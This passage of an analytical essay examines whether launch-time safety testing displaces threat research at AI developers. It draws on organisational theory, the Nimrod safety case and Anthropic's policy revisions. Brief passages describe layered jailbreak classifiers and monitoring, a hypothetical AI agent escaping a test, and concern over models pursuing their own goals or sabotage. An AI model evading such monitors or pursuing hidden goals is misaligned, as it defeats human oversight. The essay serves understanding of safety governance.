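| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

When the reward for launch work doubles, the person works twice as hard and gives up research entirely, despite enjoying it as much as before. A manager who could see only launch work and total hours would be very pleased with the change.

If the employer cuts the reward *b* below about 1.3 in this example, the person does only research and the launch work doesn't get done. Holmstrom and Milgrom avoid this problem by assuming that people will do a certain amount of work without performance pay, because they enjoy it up to a point. Within that range, an employee on a fixed salary doesn't mind which task comes first and will do what the employer asks. A flat salary can therefore be the best contract when one important task can't be measured, even if the employer could measure and reward the other.

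How well this fits an AI developer depends on what its managers can see. They can see some research output, since they can count papers. But if they rewarded papers, the same logic would push staff towards publishable results and away from work such as a biological threat model too dangerous to publish. The strength of people's own motivation also matters. With *m* = 6 instead of 3, the person would keep doing one unit of research even at the highest reward in the table. Many people presumably join these teams because they worry about catastrophic risk, so their *m* may be high.

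If rewards were the main problem, research would decline after a change in promotion criteria, even if the number of launches stayed the same. Launch work would probably get worse too, because a manager can easily check that a test has a result, but not how thorough the elicitation was. The likely result would be complete sets of tests that underestimate what the models can do.

### Firefighting

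Repenning (2001), in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*, used a simulation to show how a temporary overload can become permanent. The simulated firm launches one product every year, and each product takes two years. In its first year, engineers do preparatory work, such as finding out what customers need. In its second, they design and test it. When time is short, the product closest to launch gets priority. The chance of doing a design task wrongly in year *s* is

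*p*(*s*) = *p*₀ + *p*₁(1 − *f*(*s* − 1)),

where *f*(*s* − 1) is the share of preparatory work that the engineers finished the year before. Preparation can prevent the errors in *p*₁ but not those in *p*₀. If engineers skip preparation this year, they have more mistakes to fix next year and even less time to prepare.

Repenning then overloaded the firm for a single year. It recovered from 20 percent more work than usual but never recovered from 25 percent more, even though the workload returned to normal the following year. There is a tipping point between these two cases. In Repenning's illustration, a firm that completes 60 percent of its preparation one year completes about 70 percent the next and almost 95 percent the year after, while a firm that completes 40 percent completes only about 25 percent the next year and eventually does none.

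The tipping point exists only if the firm has enough people when it prepares properly but too few when it doesn't. A firm with enough people in both cases always recovers from a shock, and a firm with too few in both cases declines even without one. The more fully a firm uses its staff, the smaller the shock needed to push it past the tipping point.

For an assessment team, preparation would mean automating tests, updating threat models and replacing evaluations that have become too easy. A team that skips this work may discover days before a release that its main biology test no longer distinguishes a safe model from a dangerous one. Finding a substitute then takes time away from preparing for the next release. But the loop works only for research that makes later launches easier. A successful search for unlisted dangers may make them harder, because each new danger adds a test to every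 future launch. In Repenning's model, firefighting doesn't spread when preparation takes more time than it saves, so the model explains neglected evaluations well but a failure to look for new threats poorly.

Repenning also assumed fixed launch dates, so the firm shipped a worse product when it ran out of time. An AI developer can postpone a release, as OpenAI did with Astra's successor, and a developer that readily postpones releases has some protection against the spiral.

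Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies to explain why managers often fail to notice and correct the problem. In one example, a manager demands more output and gets the equivalent of six extra hours a week from each worker. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and less web-surfing. The other four come from cuts to training and process improvement, which the manager can't easily see. The manager concludes that pressure works and overestimates its effect by a factor of three. The damage appears months or years later, when it looks like a new problem.

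Escaping this trap also raises costs at first. When a BP refinery in Ohio returned to planned maintenance, its maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, and large savings came only later. A developer in the same position would have to slow its launches or pay for extra staff before it saw any benefit. Until then, outsiders with access to its records would see that each launch took more work than the last and that staff kept making emergency repairs to the same tests.

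### The pull of quick results

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploitation, which is refining what an organisation already does, from exploration, which is searching for new possibilities. Improving last year's cyber test is exploitation, and looking for a danger that nobody has listed is exploration. Organisations need both, but the returns from exploration are less certain, take longer to arrive and often go to someone other than the people who did the work. A researcher who improves a test can see the benefit at the next launch, but one who spends a year searching for new dangers may find nothing, and will then have trouble proving that there was nothing to find.

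This advantage grows with practice. As a team gets better at a familiar task, it earns more rewards for doing it, so it does more of it. The team may become so good at an inferior method that trying a better one seems like a waste of time.

March also simulated how shared beliefs go stale. In the simulation, an organisation of 50 people had an official set of beliefs about 30 features of the world, and each person had their own. People gradually adopted the official beliefs, while the official beliefs shifted towards those of the people who were more often right. Eventually everyone agreed and learning stopped. That would be harmless in a stable world, but when each feature had a 2 percent chance of changing in every period, the organisation's knowledge rose at first and then fell until it was no better than guessing. Knowledge stayed at a moderate level if each person also had a 10 percent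 chance per period of being replaced by a newcomer. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they helped because they disagreed with the shared beliefs.

In an AI developer, the official beliefs might be the safety framework's list of dangers. The comparison is imperfect because nobody in March's simulation observes the world directly, whereas testers get results from real models that can contradict what they believe. Their beliefs should therefore become outdated more slowly.

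March's argument weakens the case for blaming the launch calendar, because a team with no deadlines could still spend years refining tests for the dangers it knows best. But March also warned that organisations that only explore collect undeveloped ideas and never become good at anything. If familiar work were crowding out exploration, one would expect a steady flow of good papers on established dangers, while outsiders and recent recruits identified most of the new dangers.

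### Why launches might help research

All these arguments assume that launch work and research compete. They may instead be complements, meaning that doing more of one makes the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, then under their formula the school should reward test scores more.

One change to the invented case reverses its result. The original cost of effort, (*a* + *r*)²/2, expands to (*a*² + 2*ar* + *r*²)/2, and the middle term makes each kind of work more tiring for someone already doing the other. If the cost is (*a*² − *ar* + *r*²)/2 instead, each kind makes the other less tiring. With *m* = 3, raising the launch reward from 1.5 to 2 to 3 then increases research from about 2.2 to 2.5 to 3. So rewarding launches can either eliminate research or encourage it, depending on whether each kind of work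 makes the other more or less tiring.

There are good reasons to expect launch work to help research somewhat. Testers work with a new model before outsiders can, and they may notice strange behaviour that nobody would have thought to look for. Even routine tests can suggest new research, as they did for Phuong's team at Google DeepMind. But a team may learn a great deal from its third launch of the year and almost nothing from its fifteenth, though both take the same amount of time, so research output could rise with the number of launches up to a point and then fall. If launch work helped research a lot, many papers would begin with something that surprised a tester during a launch, and researchers who stayed away from launches would produce less useful work.

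Automation is another way to free time for research. If the invented team halved the work per launch to 30 person-weeks, twelve launches would take 39 percent of its year instead of 78. Even if the software took 90 person-weeks to build, it would save that much time in three launches. Automation can also spread the work more evenly. Harvard Business Review reports that some software companies have gone from testing large batches of code every 90 days to testing small batches several times a day. An AI developer could similarly test versions of a model throughout its training and have less to do just before release.

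But the saved time doesn't automatically go to research. If the company doubled its launches to 24, they would again take 78 percent of the year. In the successful programmes that Repenning and Sterman studied, leaders often explicitly reserved the saved time for further improvement. Elsewhere, many organisations under cost and schedule pressure were soon tempted to cut staff or raise their targets. Automation would therefore probably reduce the hours per launch at any competent developer, but increase research only where managers protected the time.

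A hard deadline might also help research that would otherwise drift. A scientist can refine a measurement indefinitely, but a launch forces a decision about whether it is good enough to rely on. In March's terms, the launch gives exploration some of the quick, clear feedback it normally lacks. This is plausible, but deadlines favour questions a team can answer in time, and a team that must succeed at the first attempt will tend to choose the safest approach. If deadlines helped research, new methods would often appear first in system cards, and projects with no launch attached would tend to remain unfinished.

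### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these mechanisms look the same from outside, since each could produce punctual system cards and few papers on new dangers. Watching what happens when conditions change is more informative. For each mechanism, the table lists the expected effects of two such changes if that mechanism acted alone.

| Mechanism | Six months with no launches | Twice as many staff, same number of launches |
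|---|---|---|
| Too few people | Research recovers quickly | Research grows sharply |
| Rewards for visible work | Staff start early on the next launch | Each person divides their time as before |
| Firefighting | Research recovers only if the team catches up on its preparation | Research recovers once the newcomers are useful |
| Preference for quick results | More research on familiar dangers | The same, unless the newcomers think differently |
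| Launches as a source of ideas | Research continues for a while, then runs short of new material | More research by staff who work on launches |

Launch work could displace research for several reasons at once. A team might become overloaded because it has too few people, then stay overloaded because it is always handling urgent problems. Managers might respond by rewarding whoever gets the next system card out, and those rewards would keep research low even after the company had hired enough staff.

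Papers are slow to show whether launch work is displacing research. Those published during a busy season may come from research done in quiet months the year before, so a team can appear productive for some time after its research has stopped. A pause in launches is also an unreliable sign that a team has time for research. OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra's successor may not have freed its assessors, because a model that fails its safety tests probably makes more work for them than one that passes.

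## What happened to safety units in other industries?

Older industries have better records than AI developers of what their safety staff did day to day. Researchers have observed these staff at work, and public inquiries have examined internal documents relating to fatal accidents. Some safety units mostly followed procedures for their own sake, while others used equally routine paperwork to find dangers that nobody had noticed.

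### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes two things that companies tend to confuse. "Safety work" is any activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as a risk assessment or an audit. The "safety of work" is the prevention of injury. *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, explains that safety work affects the safety of work only through a chain of steps. For example, an induction course has to change what new workers know, which has to change what they do on site, and either step can fail.

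Rae and Provan divided safety work into four categories. Social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety, as when a meeting opens with a few words about it. Demonstrated safety work proves safety to outsiders, for example when staff write a document because an inspector will ask for it. Administrative safety work keeps the rules and the management system running, and physical safety work changes the workplace. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post critical of their paper, objects that none of the four covers helping people tackle risk.

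The paper's central claim is that safety work is mainly a performance. The safety of work is extremely hard to measure, so companies offer evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan don't conclude that companies should stop, because a company that did no safety work could not convince outsiders it was doing enough and would eventually be unable to operate.

At an AI developer, a system card is mostly demonstrated safety work, and a new classifier that blocks dangerous answers is closer to physical safety work. A launch test could be either, depending on whether anyone would change the model because of the result. Threat research is hard to classify because it also affects the world only through a long chain of steps. The distinction is therefore not a reason to prefer research over launch work in general, but it is a reason to check what people did differently after either one.

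Provan, Rae and Dekker observed safety professionals at work for *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (2019). The professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social safety work, and found physical safety work difficult to do within their organisations. Line managers' objectives took priority over the professionals' advice. The professionals often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and they did not use safety science to guide their practice. The findings don't establish that the same people had once spent more of their effort on physical safety, so they don't show that the work had drifted away from it.

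Later research has looked at how unhelpful safety work accumulates. In 2018, Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make operational work safer. Clutter grows when staff duplicate a requirement, apply it where the risk doesn't exist, or specify it in needless detail. Provan found a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product.

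Safety clutter persists because adding a requirement is easier than removing one. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), from an Australian professional body, describes building firms that responded to serious incidents with blanket rules and then kept them. One safety coordinator said a policy "does not match what we actually do now". OpenAI has done better, retiring tests that its models had outgrown and dropping risk ratings it never used. But a developer can freely remove only the requirements it set itself, and some requirements are now law.

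### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft (XV230) caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the broader causes and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

The fuel that caught fire had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped through its joints into a bay containing a pipe of very hot air. The crew could not fight a fire there. The manufacturers had created this danger in stages, installing the pipe in about 1969, extending the hot-air system ten years later and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

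The Nimrod's safety case had been a good opportunity to find it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting, and regulations introduced in 2002 required one for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes a passage of the review saying that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

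The safety case described the air force's aircraft as safer than it was. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists the most important errors.

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
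| Insulation kept the surface of the pipes cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

Anyone who flew or maintained Nimrods could have corrected the second row. But hardly anyone at their base knew the safety case existed, and the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

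Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reprinted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how the safety case was approved. BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". Among them was H73, the fire hazard from the pipe. BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how much remained unfinished. QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports, and the ministry's team later classed H73 as "tolerable". Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise".

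Nimrod is the standard example of paperwork replacing safety, but it supports a narrower conclusion than critics of AI developers might like. The safety case was supposed to be the investigation of the fire risk, so it didn't take time away from one. Haddon-Cave concluded that proper care in preparing it would have prevented the loss. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he condemned a culture of "paper safety" but called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", writing them in-house, keeping them short and giving front-line staff a major role.

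The time pressure came from cost cuts and reorganisation. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a ministry trying to cut the costs of its logistics organisation by 20 percent while it reorganised repeatedly and supported two wars. In 1998 a review team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to get "a quart out of a pint pot", but officials dismissed this as "crew-room level" comment. The leader of the ministry's Nimrod team later gave the safety case too little attention because he was preoccupied with savings and reorganisation. A business target thus weakened both the required document and the thinking it was meant to contain. Launch targets could do the same at an AI developer, and the remedy would then be more time for both assessments and research.

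### Decoupling and audit

Sociologists call the gap between what an organisation professes and what it achieves "decoupling". *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) summarises two forms of it that Bromley and Powell distinguished in 2012. In policy-practice decoupling, people don't do what the policy requires. The ministry's Nimrod team, for example, had a safety management plan and did not follow it. In means-ends decoupling, people follow the policy, but it has little to do with the goal. For example, a construction firm may faithfully record every injury and treat the total as a measure of serious danger, although AIHS reports that this measure is unreliable.

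Bromley and Powell expected the second form to spread. As the public demands more transparency, an organisation that ignores its policy risks a scandal, so it carries out the policy whether or not the policy works. This is most likely when outcomes are hard to measure, staff champion a cause that came from outside, and the organisation faces conflicting demands. Frontier-risk teams fit all three conditions fairly well. If the theory holds for them, disclosure laws will make developers run every test they promised without making the tests any better at detecting danger. The theory comes from other kinds of organisation, and nobody has yet tested this prediction on frontier-risk teams.

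In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors can rarely examine all of an organisation's work, so they examine its systems of control, and the organisation learns to produce systems that auditors can examine. Power called the result a ritual because it reassures people even when it reveals little about the work. When an audit misses a disaster, people usually ask for more auditing. Haddon-Cave quotes a railway inspector who described this kind of auditing in evidence after the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

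Power thought audit could go wrong in two ways. An organisation may keep auditors occupied away from its real work, which continues unchanged, or it may reorganise that work around what auditors can check. Power called the second colonisation. It closely resembles compliance drift, since a test score is easier to audit than a researcher's hunch.

### AI ethics staff and the product launch

The closest precedent inside technology companies is the ethics and responsible-AI teams that tried to make products fairer and less harmful before frontier-risk teams became prominent. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former members of these teams. Four of them worked in machine learning without an ethics role and described the teams from outside. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks and other events in 2022. Many people refused to be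 interviewed, often because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice.

Most product teams were friendly, but they had a launch date to meet. One interviewee recalled the typical reply as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch". Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after they had trained a model, when any large change would delay its release. Another interviewee said that no vice-president had an incentive to hold up a colleague's launch. Individuals who pressed for a delay felt they were risking their careers.

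Metrics made this worse because product teams had quarterly targets for revenue or users, and ethics staff had nothing comparable. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it, and never saw any. Trying to measure fairness also took time that ethics staff could have spent improving the products. When they offered engineers tools for examining how a model treated different groups, some engineers asked only what score they had to reach. Frequent reorganisations then broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to persuade colleagues; the intern had three bosses in three months.

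These accounts match the theory that people neglect work their employer doesn't reward. But unlike frontier-risk teams, most of the ethics staff had no formal place in the launch process. The minority whose companies required impact assessments usually liked them. Interviewees doubted that a checklist would fix a problem by itself but thought it would bring in experts who could. So they mostly wanted more of the procedure that critics fear has taken over frontier-risk teams.

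The sample is small and consists largely of people with grievances. One of the four researchers worked at Google. Product managers might have given a different account, but of the six who answered a separate inquiry, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

### Where routine work succeeded

Checklists are among the most routine kinds of safety work, and pilots have relied on them since the 1930s. In 1935 a prototype Boeing bomber crashed on a test flight because the crew had left its controls locked. Army pilots responded with short lists of steps to complete at each stage of a flight, and the practice spread throughout aviation. Checklists work only if crews use them, and in 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit missed one, took off without extending the wing flaps and crashed, killing 156 people.

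The evidence from surgery is better measured but less consistent. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients, and complications from 11 to 7 percent. They compared the hospitals with their own past, so other improvements could explain some of the fall. Urbach and colleagues (2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario before and after the hospitals adopted checklists, and found no significant reduction in deaths or complications. Haugen and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design, introducing the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent.

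A common explanation for the Ontario result is that hospitals adopted the checklist without the conversation it was supposed to prompt. They had to report publicly whether they used checklists, and almost all said they did, but a surgical team can tick every box without discussing anything.

Incident reports are more relevant to threat research, because they can reveal dangers nobody has listed. In December 1974 an airliner hit a hillside near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks earlier but had warned only their own colleagues. In 1976 the United States set up a national reporting system to share such warnings. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system, removes names from the reports, and shares what it learns. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional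 violations that people report promptly. NASA's researchers have used the reports to study how crews communicate, and this research helped shape modern flight training.

In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at a nuclear plant in Ohio. The same kind of failure led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island 18 months later. Plants were already required to file event reports, and from 1979 the US nuclear regulator had engineers use them for research, estimating how close each event had come to damaging a reactor's core. Their first study found 169 near misses from 1969 to 1979.

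### What separates the good cases from the bad

Whether somebody with relevant knowledge uses the paperwork matters more than how much of it there is. Volume does not explain the difference, since a nuclear plant produces enormous amounts of paperwork. Pilots read a checklist moments before they need it, and the regulator's engineers had the job of studying event reports. Nobody in the three organisations that handled the Nimrod safety case read it carefully.

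Staff also have to be willing to report bad news. Workers at one company told Provan, "We will only ever report things that we can't hide", because they expected managers to judge them for reporting problems. Pilots have less reason to hide a mistake from NASA. The Nimrod teams had no similar safeguard against their own optimism. They started from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe and looked for documents to support it.

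Safety units also need to start work early. The Military Aviation Authority warns that a safety case begun after engineers have finished a design tends to become a defence of that design, because redesign would cost too much. Ethics staff who saw a model only after training had the same problem. Frontier-risk testers can avoid it by examining early versions of a model, while the developer can still change the training or the release date.

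### How far the comparison holds

The Nimrod's designers and engineers did not need a new theory to recognise the danger of fuel near a hot pipe. AI assessors don't have a complete list of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, so they could do everything Haddon-Cave recommended and still miss one of them. Checklists are therefore a poor guide to what threat research can achieve. Incident reporting is a better guide, but the nuclear engineers understood reactors well enough to calculate how close a stuck valve had come to causing a meltdown, and no comparable method exists for an AI agent that escapes from a test.

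Success is also harder to measure at AI developers. Haynes and colleagues could detect an improvement because about 56 patients died in the first part of their study, which gave them a baseline for comparison. Nobody can compare the number of AI catastrophes before and after a developer adopts a safety framework. By Rae and Provan's reasoning, this makes developers especially likely to offer evidence of safety work in place of evidence of safety.

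At its 2025 pace, OpenAI would release about 20 flagship models in the four years it took to prepare the Nimrod safety case. Frequent releases might keep AI documents from being neglected, as many military safety cases were, but they also tempt staff to reuse old arguments. The Military Aviation Authority advises organisations to worry when all their safety cases start to look alike. It also says civil aviation can divide its safety arguments among manufacturers, maintenance firms and airlines because commercial flying takes place in a stable, well-understood setting. AI developers, by contrast, release general-purpose models while customers are still working out where and how to use them.

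Outside inspection of AI developers is also weaker than in nuclear power or aviation. American nuclear plants have government inspectors permanently on site, and aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Outside evaluators of AI models have mostly worked by invitation, and the new state laws mainly require documents. Provan and Rae warned their audience of inspectors that regulators who can't watch the work itself tend to regulate the safety work around it, which gives companies good reason to produce more of that safety work. Independent review can also fail, as QinetiQ's did, if the reviewer lacks the time or expertise to examine the system or has no duty to report what is wrong with it.

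## Did Anthropic's safety policy distort its safety work?

Holden Karnofsky has made the most detailed insider argument that a safety framework misdirected effort. In 2023 he helped METR, an independent evaluator, develop the idea behind these frameworks. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy, and led the rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. In a post that day, he said the old version had been distorting the company's work on safeguards and its judgements of risk every day. He was defending his own project and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral witness. But he described pressures and mistakes that an outsider could hardly have documented.

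The original policy, from September 2023, consisted largely of conditional promises. If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would have stricter safeguards in place, and if it couldn't do so in time, it would pause. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), defining ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and leaving ASL-4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in later. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

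Karnofsky mainly hoped that such a policy would act as a forcing function, a rule or deadline that makes people do important work they would otherwise put off. He also hoped it would give governments practices to copy and create more agreement about the risks. He says that getting one company to stop on its own was never a core goal.

### Testing every three months

The most direct evidence that required work displaced research at Anthropic predates Karnofsky's post. The 2023 policy required a new round of tests every three months. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over fuller testing and better methods, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Critics make a very similar complaint about launch work, but here the pressure came from the policy's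 schedule rather than a run of releases.

The round of evaluations that finished three days late supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reported that staff used the extra time to improve their elicitation, which led to better evaluations. The 2024 revision also ended the practice of fixing tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

Anthropic gave no figures for the research time it had lost, and a company that relaxes its own rule has an interest in calling the rule harmful. Even with the longer interval, staff were still debugging their tests in a hurry when they assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

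### A safeguard that the policy produced

Karnofsky's best example in the old policy's favour is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The ASL-3 deployment standard required strong protection against people with modest resources who wanted help with chemical or biological weapons. In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan with four layers: restricting who had access, scanning prompts and answers as they appeared, checking conversations again afterwards, and responding quickly to new jailbreaks. In the later check, a model that was cheap to run would pass suspicious conversations to a stronger one. Anthropic activated the standard in May 2025.

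Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something very much like the policy. Researchers worked on the classifiers that do the scanning largely because the policy created pressure to develop them. Engineers also had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with complaints about blocked harmless questions, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and make sure that partner companies offering Claude ran the same checks. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities. They cooperated because the company had a public goal, backed by its leadership, and an officer whose job was to pursue it.

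The paperwork seems to have helped too. Anthropic wrote a report explaining why it believed it met the standard, and Karnofsky, who worked on it, says that gathering the information in one place showed the company where its defences were weakest. Unlike the Nimrod safety case, the report also influenced later discussions. When someone proposed weakening a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

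How much credit the policy deserves is a matter of judgement. Anthropic notes that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. They may have followed its example, or the idea may have been obvious enough that Anthropic would have built classifiers even without the policy. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort, and he doesn't count this threat among the very gravest. But it is no longer purely hypothetical. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could support biological weapons development (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*).

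The classifiers support the defenders of routine compliance in the dispute over research time. A requirement specified which problem researchers had to solve, and they solved enough of it to meet the standard.

### Security aimed at a doubtful target

The policy's effect on information security was more mixed. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic expanded its security work faster, which Karnofsky thinks was good. It also concentrated on preventing the theft of model weights, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers those limits a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all kinds of attack. He takes some of the blame because he had argued for the emphasis on weights.

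Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required preventing even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such people, in which case Anthropic would probably have met it without the new limits.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover. Anthropic explained that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to make this possible. The argument is sensible, but because the change came so close to the release, Anthropic may also have been fitting the standard to the work it had already done. The public record doesn't show whether the argument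 or the deadline led to the change.

### When a finding costs too much

Karnofsky's most serious charge concerns the levels above ASL-3, which Anthropic had barely defined but which staff generally took to require protection against state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, described its own highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

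An invented example shows what this can do to an assessment. Suppose staff think there is a probability *p* that a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, safeguards would prevent harm worth *H*, and applying them costs the company *C* either way. A company that simply weighs the two will apply the safeguards when *pH* > *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*H*.

If *H* is 100 and the safeguards cost 5, a suspicion of just over 5 percent is enough. If the only adequate safeguard is a long pause that costs 80, staff need to be more than 80 percent sure. The same evidence, putting *p* at 40 percent, therefore leads to safeguards in the first case and none in the second.

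The old policy tied the decision to pause to a finding of fact, which could bias the finding without anyone being dishonest. Anthropic couldn't easily say that a model had probably crossed the threshold but that a pause would do more harm than good. Unless it used an escape clause about reckless competitors, it could avoid a pause only by finding that the model had not crossed the threshold or that its safeguards were adequate. Everyone who wanted the company to carry on had a reason to prefer those findings, including people who believed that Anthropic's success was good for safety. This would probably lead staff to spend more time arguing that a high score doesn't count and less time looking for tests that might produce another.

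Karnofsky confirms that he felt an "enormous amount" of pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in and made unreasonable calls, and he gives no example of an assessment that came out wrong. His testimony is therefore good evidence that the pressure existed but weak evidence about its effects.

Anthropic's handling of automated research is one example of how staff coped. Under the old policy, a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic would cross a threshold called AI R&D-4. The company would then have to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published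 a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. A report is much less disruptive than a pause, so Anthropic could produce one without settling the question. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy removed the threshold.

### The zone of ambiguity

Incentives matter more when test results are unclear, and Anthropic says it is in a "zone of ambiguity" on biological risk. Its models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But these results don't show that the risk is high, because a model can pass such tests without being much use to someone trying to make a weapon. Slower studies, including a laboratory trial, have not resolved this uncertainty, partly because stronger models come out before the studies finish.

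Rapid launches can also harm research that isn't rushed, because by the time the researchers have an answer, it concerns last year's model.

From October 2024, Anthropic also put the burden of proof on its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Nobody can honestly make that case once a model passes the quick tests, so the company has to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did so with ASL-3. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk it was guarding against was high. The precaution was reasonable because its demands on the company were manageable. At the next level, the same rule would have meant pausing on evidence too weak to persuade competitors or governments to act.

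Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious, achievable and clearly worth the effort. Resistance to jailbreaks met the first two of these conditions. The security standard was either too easy or unachievable, depending on the reader. Its higher levels were so hard to reach that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope that the deadline didn't come.

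Most of this concerns safeguards and judgements of risk. Karnofsky warns that safety-minded employees often do much of the work these policies create, which can divert them from what should be their top priorities, and that people who find a requirement unreasonable will follow its wording but ignore its purpose. But he names no threat research that Anthropic dropped because of the policy. On that question, the changelog entry about testing every three months is better evidence than his post.

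### The case that the promise was working

The critics see much of what Karnofsky calls distortion as the pressure a company naturally feels when it nears a point at which it has promised to stop. In their view, the promise is valuable only because it still applies then.

Critics also dispute Anthropic's suggestion that it had promised less than people thought. In his April 2026 post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an earlier exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the complainant evidently hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast. Mowshowitz argued that the company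 benefited from this impression and did too little to correct it. People had decided whether to work for Anthropic or oppose it partly because of that promise.

The critics also see a pattern. Several recalled that Anthropic's supporters had once said the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, said he had never believed in the policy and asked only that others learn from having been wrong. In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz read the new version as containing "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. Under that version, Anthropic itself judges whether the arguments it promises to make are good.

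Not all critics of the change wanted to keep the old rules. Habryka called the policy unworkable and said Anthropic should never have published it. But he also said that people who break promises should be held accountable, even when breaking them is right. Mowshowitz agreed and gave the company credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between its promise and a release.

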